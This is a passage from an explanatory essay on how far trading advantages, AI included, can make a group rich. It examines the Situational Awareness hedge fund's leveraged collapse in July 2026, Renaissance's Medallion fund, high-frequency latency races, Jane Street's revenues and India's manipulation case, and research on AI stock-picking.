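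If a better forecast doubles the edge to 1%, the most profitable order becomes four times as large and the maximum profit rises eightfold, to about $370,000. This is the part of the arithmetic that most favours the elite, because a moderate advantage in forecasting can produce a much larger advantage in profit. Better execution also raises the maximum profit, which would quadruple if the fund's AI halved Y by hiding its orders more effectively.

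Competition reduces the profit. If two funds have the same forecast and each buys $27.8 million, their combined buying raises the cost to 0.47% and each makes only about $8,000. If a third fund does the same, all three lose money. Sensible funds would expect this and buy less. If each of two funds bought the most profitable amount given what the other was buying, each would buy $20 million and make $20,000. Ten funds choosing the same way would make about $1,350 each, or $13,500 in total, less than a third of what one fund could have made alone.

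A leading fund therefore profits mainly from what it knows that its rivals don't. If the leader predicts a price of $100.50, and rivals who predict $100.40 trade first, the leader's edge shrinks to ten cents, a fifth of what it was. Maximum profit depends on the cube of the edge, so less than 1% of that profit remains.

### A rough ceiling for perfect one-day foresight

An AI's one-day edge cannot be bigger than the price movement itself. This suggests a rough ceiling, which is the profit of a trader who knows how far every share in the world will move the next day. The calculation below is illustrative and not a published estimate.

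If the trader can predict all of a typical day's price movement, the edge a equals the volatility s. With Y = 1, the best order is 4/9 of the day's trading, and the maximum profit is (4/27) × s × V. At a volatility of 2%, this is about 0.3% of turnover. The World Federation of Exchanges' *FY 2025 Market Highlights* reports $203.6 trillion of share trading in 2025, up 37% from the year before. At that turnover, a trader with perfect one-day foresight would make about $600 billion a year.

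This would be an enormous sum for one group to make, but it is about 0.5% of world GDP and little more than 1% of world spending on human labour. Earning it would also require perfect forecasts. A 0.5% edge in every share on every trading day, which would already be remarkable, would earn about $9.4 billion a year by the same formula.

Small changes in the assumptions change the ceiling a lot. The formula includes the cost of buying but not of selling again. If selling costs as much as buying, the ceiling falls to about $150 billion. Price movements also vary in size, and because profit depends on the cube of the edge, the big ones matter most. Averaging over a bell-shaped spread of movements gives a ceiling of nearly $1 trillion. The ceiling also rises with turnover. *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report* (2026), from the European financial industry association AFME, reports that average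 daily share trading in Europe was up 21% on a year earlier.

The calculation also applies the square-root law to trading far larger than anyone has tested it on. The trader would account for 44% of all share trading, around $90 trillion a year, and there is no reason to think prices would respond as they do to an ordinary large order. The formula doesn't allow for rivals' reactions either. Sellers would soon learn that one buyer was always right, and would raise their prices or refuse to trade whenever they suspected that buyer was in the market. This would raise Y, so the true limit on daily share trading is probably well below $600 billion.

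The figure could be higher for all trading, because it leaves out currencies, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Exchanges handled about 94 billion derivatives contracts in 2025, although some of the profit from trading them would come from the same forecasts about the same shares.

Long-term holdings are a more serious omission. Prices move further in a year than in a day, so a forecast of next year's price can justify a much larger order. For the share in the example, a 5% edge over a year would be worth up to $46 million, four times as much as using a 0.5% edge on every trading day of that year. Under the same law, perfect foresight a year ahead would be worth $9.5 trillion a year, about 16 times as much as perfect one-day foresight. The law would almost certainly not hold at that scale, because the trader would have to take positions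 of around $90 trillion when all the world's listed shares are worth $152 trillion. Seeing a year ahead would also be far harder for an AI, which would have to anticipate inventions, elections and wars that nobody has yet set in motion. But a group that could do even part of this would gain more from buying and holding companies than from trading their shares every day.

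## Leverage, and the fund that bet on AI

An investor whose forecast will take a year or more to come true has a reason to borrow. A new fund rarely has enough money to buy as many shares as its forecast would justify, and other people may soon reach the same view. If the fund puts $100 million of its own money into shares that double, it makes $100 million. If it also borrows $300 million to buy four times as many shares, it makes $400 million before interest.

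Leverage is the ratio of a fund's assets to its own money, so this fund's leverage is 4. The fund owes the lender $300 million whether the shares rise or fall, so it takes all the gains and losses.

### How borrowing can end a good bet

A fund's own money is its equity. At leverage L, a fall of d in the price of its shares leaves this fraction of the equity:

equity = 1 − Ld

At a leverage of 4, the fund has $4 of shares and $3 of debt for every dollar of its own money. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $3.60. The fund still owes $3, so its equity is now 60 cents. It has lost 40% of its money, and its leverage has risen to 6 even though it hasn't bought any more shares.

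The lender may now make a margin call, a demand that the borrower add cash or sell assets after losses. If the fund has no spare cash and has to return to a leverage of 4, it can hold only $2.40 of shares against its 60 cents of equity. It must sell $1.20 of its remaining $3.60 of shares, or a third.

Suppose the price then returns to where it started. The fund's remaining shares are worth $2.67 and it owes $1.80, so it has 87 cents, a loss of 13% even though the share price has not changed. If the price had dropped 25% before the fund could sell anything, the fund would have had nothing left, and a later doubling of the price would not have helped. Falls this large are common in volatile shares. In the standard model of random price movements, a share with an expected return of 20% a year and a volatility of 50% has about an even chance of being 25% below its starting price at some point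 in the first year.

Forced sales can also cause further losses through market impact. If the fund began with $10 billion of its own money, it has to sell $12 billion of shares after the 10% fall. If that equals a normal day's trading in those shares, and they typically move 4% a day, the square-root law suggests that the sale pushes the price down by roughly another 4%. The fund then loses nearly $1 billion on the shares it kept and has to sell about $2.9 billion more. Other traders who guess what is happening can sell first and make the fall worse.

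The Kelly rule, named after John Kelly, who worked out a version for gamblers in 1956, gives the leverage at which money grows fastest in the long run:

best leverage = expected excess return / variance

The excess return is the return above the interest rate, and the variance is the square of the volatility. An excess return of 20% and a volatility of 50% give a ratio of 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. Someone holding such shares should keep a fifth of their money in cash rather than borrow to buy more.

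The expected growth rate, again measured above the interest rate, is:

growth = L × excess return − L² × variance / 2

The typical investor's wealth grows at 8% a year at a leverage of 0.8 and stops growing at 1.6. At a leverage of 4, it shrinks at a continuously compounded rate of 120% a year, a loss of about 70% in one year. The average across all possible outcomes is still a gain, because a few lucky investors make enormous profits.

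A more optimistic forecast justifies more borrowing. For an investor who expects an excess return of 100% a year from the same shares, the best leverage is 4. But if the true figure is 50%, which would still be extraordinary, a leverage of 4 gives no growth. An investor can therefore be right that the shares will rise and still borrow far too much.

### From an essay to $45 billion

The hedge fund Situational Awareness tested this on a very large scale. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, joined OpenAI's "Superalignment" safety team in 2023. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June, he published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*, about how quickly AI was advancing (Fortune, 2025). He launched the fund soon afterwards with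 no professional investing experience. Its first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe (Fortune, 2026).

Aschenbrenner expected better AI to require far more chips, memory, data centres and electricity than other investors thought. The fund bought shares in companies that would supply them, such as the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy, and CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI. It also shorted companies that AI might harm, especially software makers. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The fund also bought a private stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude.

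According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German stock-market site, the fund started with about $225 million and returned 193% after fees in 2025. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports a further 439% return in the first half of 2026. Together, these early returns would have multiplied the first investors' money almost sixteenfold.

They do not account for the fund's size. Sixteen times $225 million is $3.6 billion, while CNBC put peak assets at $45 billion, a figure The Decoder also cites. Most of the difference must have come from later investors and the gains on their money. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness's Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) puts the assets at "well over $20 billion". *צדו אותו*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives about $100 billion at the peak, including borrowed money. CNBC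 counted eight employees, four of them working on investments.

### July 2026

An index of 30 chip companies rose almost 90% in the second quarter and then fell more than 20% in July, as Morrow and Towfighi (2026) reported in *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*. Investors had begun to doubt that the enormous spending on AI would pay off. The shares the fund held did much worse than the index. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, which draws on Aschenbrenner's later letter to investors, reports that SK Hynix and Kioxia, another memory-chip maker, fell 55–65%. Some of the software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against rose by as much as 50%.

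Short positions often protect a fund when the whole market falls. Mint reports that at the beginning of July the fund's holdings were worth 1.6 times its own money, and its short positions were equal to its own money. If every share had fallen 10%, the fund would have lost 16% of its money on its holdings and made 10% on its short positions. But both depended on the same forecast about AI, so when investors turned against that forecast, the fund lost on both. Traders call this a "Texas hedge", according to Globes, which also reports that Jefferies and Barclays were among the banks that declined to work with the fund.

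Reports disagree widely about the fund's leverage. Globes says it borrowed about $3 for every dollar of its own, which would make its leverage 4, and News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) cites CNBC for a similar figure. Mint's lower figures fit the outcome better. Cabot Wealth's *Hedge Fund Intrigue*, an investment newsletter, says the fund's core holdings fell by 35–47% in a few weeks. With a leverage of 4 across the whole fund, that fall would have wiped it out unless it had sold a lot on the way down. At 1.6, a 40% fall would have cost it 64% of its money, close to the 67% loss that Reuters' *With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again* reports for July. The figure of 4 may describe only the part of the portfolio that banks were financing.

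Days before the crisis became public, Aschenbrenner reported the 439% gain and invited investors to add money by 1 August. Within days, falling share prices and margin calls from the banks forced the fund to sell. Semafor compared the case with Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 left lenders that acted slowly with heavy losses. Those losses may help explain why the fund's lenders pressed it so hard.

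On Wednesday 29 July, the fund tried to raise cash by selling part of its Anthropic stake. Anthropic had to approve any transfer, so the fund could approach only firms that already held Anthropic shares. It offered them a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours, according to Dina (2026), in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*. One investor who took a call about the stake concluded at once that the fund was in trouble. Dina's title is misleading, because the fund agreed to sell for $3.5 billion but pulled out on Thursday morning, as 张 reports in *华尔街"AI股神"7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

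Word spread, and short sellers targeted the fund's shares, which were easy to identify because the fund was famous. Aschenbrenner told his investors that the situation had become "essentially similar to a bank run", according to Financial Express' *'Very expensive scars'*. One reader of Katja Grace's summary expected other traders to notice an advantage quickly, and they noticed the fund's weakness just as quickly.

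The buyer was Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, which manages $71 billion. After hearing rumours, Griffin's staff contacted Aschenbrenner on Wednesday morning and spent the night studying his positions. On Thursday they bought most of his fund's $16 billion portfolio of listed shares. Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Take Big Hit in July After Bruising AI Selloff* reports a 10% discount, which would be about $1.6 billion on the whole portfolio. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Citadel took only the part financed with borrowed money. Few firms could have done the deal. The large hedge fund Millennium and the trading firm Jane Street looked at the portfolio and declined, according to Barchart's *Billionaire Ken Griffin Just Saved Situational Awareness*.

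Prices jumped once the forced seller was gone. Cabot Wealth reports gains of up to 30% in SK Hynix and 40% in Bloom Energy. Citadel's flagship fund, which had made 0.45% for the year before the last week of July, finished the month up 5.9%. In November, the trade publication Risk named Citadel its *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) and noted that the firm had closed the positions at a profit.

Schick reports in *Hedgefonds von deutschem KI-Wunderkind* that Situational Awareness had about $10 billion left, roughly half of it the Anthropic stake. This does not quite match the other figures, since a 67% loss on $45 billion would have left about $15 billion.

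### Subpoenas, a new portfolio and a long letter

The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then subpoenaed the fund's banks. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, reported in August that the SEC wanted information about the fund's trading. They added that an SEC inquiry can end without any action and need not mean that the fund is its target. The fund promised to cooperate.

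The fund was soon betting on AI again. Singh reports in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* that a regulatory filing showed nine positions worth $1.58 billion at the end of September. About two-thirds of that value was in call options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It can multiply gains much as borrowing does, but the owner cannot lose more than the option cost and no lender can demand more money. However, an option can expire worthless before a correct forecast comes true.

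AI shares fell again in October. The fund's largest disclosed holding, the Australian computing company SharonAI, dropped 58% that month. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* reports that by mid-November every holding in the filing had fallen, though nobody outside the fund knows whether it had already sold them.

Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors again on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of the letter. The fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, because the loss followed a much larger gain. An investment of $100 that grows by 439% and then loses 65% ends at about $189. After Anthropic listed its shares that month, private companies made up about 30% of the portfolio.

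The letter was more than 160 pages long and consisted mostly of predictions. Aschenbrenner now expected "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). He was hiring a chief risk officer and had stopped borrowing, but he did not rule out borrowing again at a lower level. *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* (Sen) reports that he had also discussed a relaunch with banks and investors but had not settled how much it would borrow or raise.

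### What the insight was worth

Aschenbrenner's success supports the second link in the argument, from a lead in AI to money. He saw earlier than most investors what AI would need, and within two years this turned his small fund, Situational Awareness, into one of the best-known in the world. Even after its July loss, the fund was up about 80% for the year. Whale Rock, a technology fund that made similar bets, lost less in July, 21.7%, but was up only 35.1% for the year.

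That comparison makes the fund look too good, because it uses the return of someone who invested in January. Anyone who joined at the beginning of July lost two-thirds of their money. The fund was far bigger by then than when it made its best returns, so its investors as a group may well have lost money.

The case challenges the argument most on compounding. The fund grew quickly partly by being right and partly by borrowing, and the borrowing made it dependent on banks that could demand cash at the worst moment. To profit from this, Citadel needed cash and people who could value the portfolio overnight, but not a better forecast about AI. An elite that borrowed little could avoid the same fate, but its money would grow more slowly.

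The forced sale caused only part of the loss. Aschenbrenner wrote that July "should have been a 50%+ drawdown", meaning that the bet itself would have lost at least half the fund's value even if he had managed it properly. If that figure is taken as exactly 50%, the mistakes cost investors about a third of the money they would otherwise have had left.

We can learn little from this about AI that trades, because people made the decisions at Situational Awareness, based on a view about the AI industry. The fund did spend an estimated $18–23 million a year on Claude, according to Mint, but Aschenbrenner wrote that the model "seemed confused" by the rise in memory-chip shares. Some funds that rely on algorithms did well in the same month, including one at Renaissance Technologies that gained 9.2%, according to News Anyway.

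## What automated trading firms have won

Renaissance Technologies, founded in 1982 by the mathematician and former code-breaker Jim Simons, has traded by algorithm for decades. Its Medallion fund probably has the best long-term record of any fund in the world. Between 1988 and 2018 Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees and had no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

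The compound rate was a little lower, at 63.3% before fees and 39.2% after, according to *Renaissance*, a post on the investment blog The 7 Circles. Over 31 years, $100 grows to about $400 million at 63.3%, $2.8 million at 39.2%, and about $1,900 at 10%, the market's annual return over the same period. Other accounts put the return after fees at 35–40% (Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020)) or 39.9% (24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026)).

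The firm did this with forecasts that were only slightly better than chance. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, said that it was "right 50.75 percent of the time". If each bet wins or loses one dollar, the average profit is 1.5 cents per bet. After 10,000 independent bets, the expected profit is $150 and the chance of being ahead is about 93%. After a million, an overall loss is practically impossible.

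### What Medallion's returns bought

Renaissance runs Medallion only for its employees and, according to The 7 Circles, appears to pay out large sums each year to keep the fund at a constant size. These payouts greatly limit the wealth its owners can build through the fund. Medallion held $3.3 billion in about 2000, according to TurtleTrader's *Jim Simons*, a repost of an article from that time. Compounded at 39.2% a year for another 18 years, that money would have become nearly $1.3 trillion. But The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* puts the fund's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion, or about $3.2 billion a year.

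The owners probably withdrew the money because Medallion couldn't invest more at the same return, not simply because they wanted to spend it. Few people withdraw savings that earn 39% a year if they can leave them where they are. Renaissance also manages funds for outsiders, and it could have used Medallion's methods there if they had worked equally well with more money. Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the returns of two of those funds "relatively mundane". In one period they trailed Medallion by 17 to 19 percentage points, according to Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It*.

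The profits made many of Simons's colleagues rich and made him one of the richest people in America, with a fortune of $21 billion when The Economist wrote about him. The profits also paid for political donations. Simons gave heavily to Democrats and Mercer to Republicans, so some of their influence presumably cancelled out. Renaissance did not use the money to take over other industries, or even most of its own.

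Medallion is still evidence against the view that competition soon removes every edge. Thousands of well-paid people knew that the fund existed and roughly what it did, yet for three decades nobody seems to have copied it well enough to reduce its returns. A small group can evidently keep a trading secret for a very long time, but this secret did not let its owners invest ever more money.

### Races lasting a few microseconds

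Medallion has to predict prices. Some other firms make part of their money by reacting first to news that everybody has.

Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.01 when the price of a contract on the whole stock market jumps in Chicago. The shares are now worth $10.05. Several trading firms see the jump at almost the same moment and send orders to buy at $10.01, while the market maker sends a message to cancel the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. This is a latency race, where latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it.

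Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, and two colleagues showed in 2015 that such profits exist even if every firm has the same information and equipment, because one message still has to arrive first. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend money on being slightly faster, and firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and space next to the exchanges' computers.

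It was hard to tell how much these races were worth because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed orders and late cancellations. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, solved this with the London Stock Exchange's complete record of messages, which Britain's financial regulator obtained for them. The record contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British listed companies on 43 trading days in autumn 2015. They looked for moments when at least two traders went after the same quote within a tiny fraction of a second, and some succeeded while others failed.

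The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value. The winner most often beat the first loser by between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which time light travels at most 3 kilometres. About 4% of the time, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let the later message win.

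A typical race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. Still, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, within a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated this from nine weeks of trading in one country, and share trading has grown a lot since. If firms still took the same share of all trading, 0.42 cents per $100, they would have made about $8.6 billion on 2025 turnover of $203.6 trillion.

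The six most successful firms won 82% of the races, and the top three won about 55%. Slower traders had almost no chance. But the leaders mostly competed with one another, and the same six firms accounted for 87% of the losses. No single firm won much more than a fifth of the races.

The most capable AI would not necessarily do well here. A frontier model takes far longer than 10 microseconds to produce a single word, so firms need simple programs that run on very fast hardware. AI might help engineers design that hardware, but the speed of light limits how much faster it can get.

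### Changing the rules of the race

Budish's remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price, instead of handling them one by one. In the example, the firms that want the $10.01 shares would all be in the same batch, so a firm that arrived a microsecond earlier would gain nothing. The firms would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards $10.05, and the market maker would usually have time to withdraw the offer.

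Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. Those costs are small to begin with, and they say that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about them, but they are a lot of money for a large investor.

One objection is that speed still matters when an order arrives just before a batch closes. *Libra* (2019) works out how much. If the batch lasts L and one trader is slower by a delay d, the chance that both get into the same batch is (L − d)/L. If each then has an even chance of getting the trade, the slower one wins with probability:

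½ × (L − d)/L

With a delay of 1 millisecond, the slower trader wins 25% of the time when batches last 2 milliseconds and 33% of the time when they last 3 milliseconds.

This point is sound for traders who are a millisecond behind, but it matters much less for the leading firms, which in London were usually only 5 to 10 microseconds apart. With a 2-millisecond batch, a 10-microsecond delay would put two firms in different batches 0.5% of the time, so the slower firm would still win 49.75% of the races. The formula also gives both firms an equal chance of winning a shared batch, whereas they would have to compete on price.

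The best batch length is harder to determine. A very short batch still rewards speed to some extent, while a long one makes investors wait to learn whether they have traded, and prices elsewhere may move in the meantime. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that both choices have drawbacks.

Major exchanges had not adopted the idea by the time of *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), but some use related ones. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside ordinary trading, and the American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets* (2026) mentions OneChronos, a newer trading system that uses auctions. Firms that profit from speed have good reason to resist a wider change, and a lobbyist for the industry has called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. But these profits exist because of the exchanges'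 rules, so new rules could remove most of them even if no rival became faster.

### Jane Street and its rivals

The biggest trading firms now earn far more than they could from latency races. Jane Street, a market maker with 3,500 employees, had $39.6 billion of net trading revenue in 2025, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. That was more than the $35.8 billion that the trading desks of JPMorgan, America's largest bank, brought in. Among Jane Street's rivals, Hudson River Trading had about $12.3 billion, and Citadel Securities, a market maker that Ken Griffin owns separately from his hedge fund, had about $12.2 billion.

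Jane Street has the highest total in these figures, but that total includes gains on long-term investments, among them a large rise in the value of its stake in Anthropic. It also includes income from a part of the firm that works like a hedge fund and holds positions for weeks or months. The total does not separate these sources of income. If the investment gains came to more than $3.8 billion, JPMorgan earned more from trading in the ordinary sense.

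The mixture became more important in 2026. Jane Street reported first-quarter trading revenue of $16.1 billion and a profit of $10.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). Finance News Network's *Jane Street Records Staggering Q1 Trading Haul* attributes the results mainly to trades held for minutes to days and to the firm's stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic and CoreWeave.

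Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, according to a source who knew the results (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, which nearly collapsed, and it had also made bad bets on Asian shares. The firm had not had a losing month for about ten years.

Even after this loss, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion since January. It must therefore have made about $55 billion by the end of June, including about $39 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Chip shares rose sharply in the same three months, which suggests that a large part of the income came from gains on its stakes in AI companies and other shares, though Jane Street has not published a breakdown.

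Its ordinary trading seems to have been much steadier. Turner Batty, a partner, told colleagues in an internal note that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever", and that it had cut the positions behind the July loss and was taking less risk in other strategies. A market maker earns a small average profit on a huge number of trades, so it can go years without a bad month, which an investor with large stakes in a few companies cannot expect.

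Jane Street has come closer than most firms to the cycle that is supposed to keep a technological elite ahead. It used computers to make money in markets and invested some of that money in AI. But it bought stakes in Anthropic and CoreWeave, which other people built and which it does not control. The stakes have made Jane Street richer without giving it exclusive use of better AI, since Anthropic also sells access to Claude to the firm's competitors.

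These earnings are small compared with the world economy. Together, the three trading firms earned $64.1 billion in 2025, or about 0.06% of world GDP. If they had spent all of it on shares, without paying staff or taxes, they could have bought 0.04% of the world's listed companies. At that rate they would need about 24 years to own 1%, and shares are only part of the world's wealth. Jane Street was earning faster in 2026, but even $40 billion every seven months is about 0.06% of world GDP.

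### The Indian case

A trader with enough money might also profit by moving prices instead of predicting them. India's financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has accused Jane Street of doing this, and the firm denies it.

The case grew out of a lawsuit Jane Street brought in New York to keep its trading strategies secret, alleging that the hedge fund Millennium was using them without permission. In April 2024 the press reported that the strategies involved Indian options, and SEBI began investigating them. On 3 July 2025 SEBI issued a 105-page interim order, published in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

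The order concerns options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Their value depends on the level of the index and, on the day they expire, on where it closes. SEBI converted the options into equivalent amounts of shares and found that, on one expiry day in January 2024, trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while fewer than 5,000 traded all three of the biggest shares in the index.

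According to SEBI, Jane Street bought shares and futures to hold the index up while building much larger positions in options that would gain when it fell. In an invented example, a trader buys $500 million of shares, pushes the index up 1%, and loses that 1%, or $5 million, when selling them. If the trader's options gain as much from the fall as a bet against $5 billion of shares would, they earn $50 million. SEBI alleges a second strategy, in which the firm traded heavily near the end of an expiry day to influence the index's closing level.

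In the scheme that SEBI describes, the trader profits from market impact, which is normally a cost. A very rich trader would have an advantage in such a scheme even with no insight into what the shares were worth.

SEBI believed Jane Street had distorted the index on 18 expiry days between January 2023 and March 2025, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). SEBI ordered the firm to hand over 48.4 billion rupees in alleged unlawful gains, which Fortune (2025) put at $570 million. This was about 13% of the $4.3 billion that Jane Street made in India over the period. The firm gained 433 billion rupees on index options and lost 72 billion on stock futures. Manipulation would produce losses on one side and larger gains on the other, but so would many ordinary trades in which one position protects another. SEBI stressed that profits were not proof of wrongdoing.

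Jane Street says that its trades were conventional index arbitrage, meaning that when the prices of the options and the shares did not match, it bought the cheaper and sold the more expensive. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that the firm repeated its denial before an Indian tribunal in October 2026. Its lawyers argued that the bank shares had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to its trades, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. SEBI's lawyer replied that the firm had still not clearly explained how it traded, and that SEBI would probably withdraw the order if the firm did so satisfactorily.

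Jane Street's best argument may be that the stock exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department had already reviewed the same trading. Both did so in late 2024 and found no proof that the firm had moved the index to benefit its options, according to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. Jane Street wants these reviews and other documents for its defence. On 21 October the tribunal postponed its decision on whether the firm could have them, according to Tiwari (2026) in *Jane Street appeal*. It had not yet considered whether there was any manipulation.

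Whoever is right, the case shows how much a trading firm depends on governments. SEBI shut Jane Street out of one of its most profitable markets overnight, before any trial. The firm deposited the full amount eleven days later, and SEBI lifted the ban within the month.

### Neither one winner nor control of finance

Leading positions in automated trading have not been very secure. Most of the firms are private, so there is no reliable ranking for every year since 2005, but some changes are well known. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares when faulty software cost it more than $400 million in under an hour in August 2012. It merged with Getco, a high-speed trading rival, the following year, and Virtu, another rival, bought the combined firm in 2017. Jane Street opened in 2000 and was little known outside the industry for years before it overtook everyone else.

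Renaissance, Citadel and Jane Street were all in business in 2005 and are still among the most successful firms. This suggests that good traders can stay near the top for decades, but not that the leading firm can keep others from passing it.

On this evidence, a few firms together dominate the fastest share trading. Jane Street may lead market making overall, though its investment gains make the size of its lead hard to judge. None of these firms dominates finance as a whole. JPMorgan's trading revenue is close to Jane Street's, and the bank also takes deposits, lends and arranges other companies' borrowing. When Jane Street issued $14.6 billion of bonds in August 2026 to reorganise its debts, JPMorgan led the sale.

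The critics are right that automated trading has not brought anyone general dominance, but its profits have had effects beyond trading. Jane Street's money helped finance Anthropic and CoreWeave when they were much smaller. If those companies become far more important than the markets where Jane Street earned the money, its stakes in them could matter more than anything it has done as a trader.

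## Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between investors

Renaissance and Jane Street built their own trading systems and kept them secret. Since late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to use a language model to read financial news and company reports. This could bring other investors closer to the leading firms or leave them further behind.

AI narrows the gap if it makes analysis cheap for everyone. A private investor can now use it to summarise a hundred company presentations in an afternoon, which would once have taken a team of analysts weeks. If enough people do this, prices will quickly reflect what the presentations contain, and the profit from reading them will mostly disappear, as Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies.

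The gap widens if AI is worth more to investors who already have data, computing power and capital. Suppose a dataset, with the staff and computers to analyse it, costs any fund $10 million a year and raises its return by one percentage point. A $10 billion fund would gain $100 million a year, but a $500 million fund would gain only $5 million, so it would lose money by buying the data.

### A model of the widening gap

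*Investor sophistication and capital income inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2019) models how information technology affects households' investment income. Households in the model decide how much to learn about each asset, and some are better at learning than others. When the technology improves, the better learners buy more of the risky assets while the rest move to safer assets that pay less, and inequality of investment income grows.

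In an invented example, Anna and Ben have $100,000 each. Bonds pay 2% a year and shares have an expected return of 8%. Anna, who is good at analysing companies, holds $60,000 of shares, Ben holds $40,000, and both keep the rest in bonds. Anna can expect to make $5,600 a year and Ben $4,400.

A new tool then gives Anna a clearer idea of what companies are worth. Shares now seem less risky to her, so she buys more, which pushes up their prices and lowers their expected return to 6.5%. Ben knows no more than before and doesn't think 6.5% is enough for the risk, so he sells her $10,000 of his shares and buys bonds. Anna now expects $5,150 a year and Ben $3,350. Both expect less than before, leaving aside the one-off gain when prices rose. But Anna's expected income is now 54% higher than Ben's, up from 27%.

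The example leaves out Anna's better choice of shares, which would widen the gap further. But part of her extra income is payment for taking more risk.

In an earlier version of the paper, Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens (2015) reported that the model reproduces the growth of investment-income inequality in the United States. This is only moderate support, because other things, such as a long rise in share prices, could have caused the same growth. The result also requires some investors to be more sophisticated than others from the start. If AI made Ben as good an analyst as Anna, the gap between them would close.

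Even if the model is right, it describes a large class of sophisticated investors who compete with one another, rather than a small group that nobody can catch. Ben could also buy an index fund, which is a better alternative than bonds.

### What funds have gained from AI

Ed deHaan, an accounting professor at Stanford, and three colleagues estimated how much a fund could have gained from AI that nobody else was using. Their "AI analyst" was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025). They first trained it on market data from 1980 to 1990 and retrained it every year to predict share returns from 170 public variables.

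The program then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020. Each quarter it replaced shares it expected to do badly with similar ones it expected to do better, while keeping the fund's level of risk and number of shares the same. Walsh (2025) reports in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* that the program changed about half of the holdings each time. After each quarter, the researchers restored the fund's real portfolio and started again.

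The human managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter on average. The AI analyst added another $17.1 million and outperformed 93% of the managers. DeHaan and his colleagues were so surprised that they spent a year looking for a mistake but didn't find one. The program relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume.

No fund could have earned all of this at the time. The standard version of the random forest dates from 2001, so managers in the 1990s did not have it. The gains also depend on other funds not using the same program. If a thousand funds had used it and each had still gained $17.1 million a quarter, they would have taken about $68 billion a year from other investors. Suzie Noh, one of deHaan's co-authors, said that if every investor used the tool, "much of the advantage would go away".

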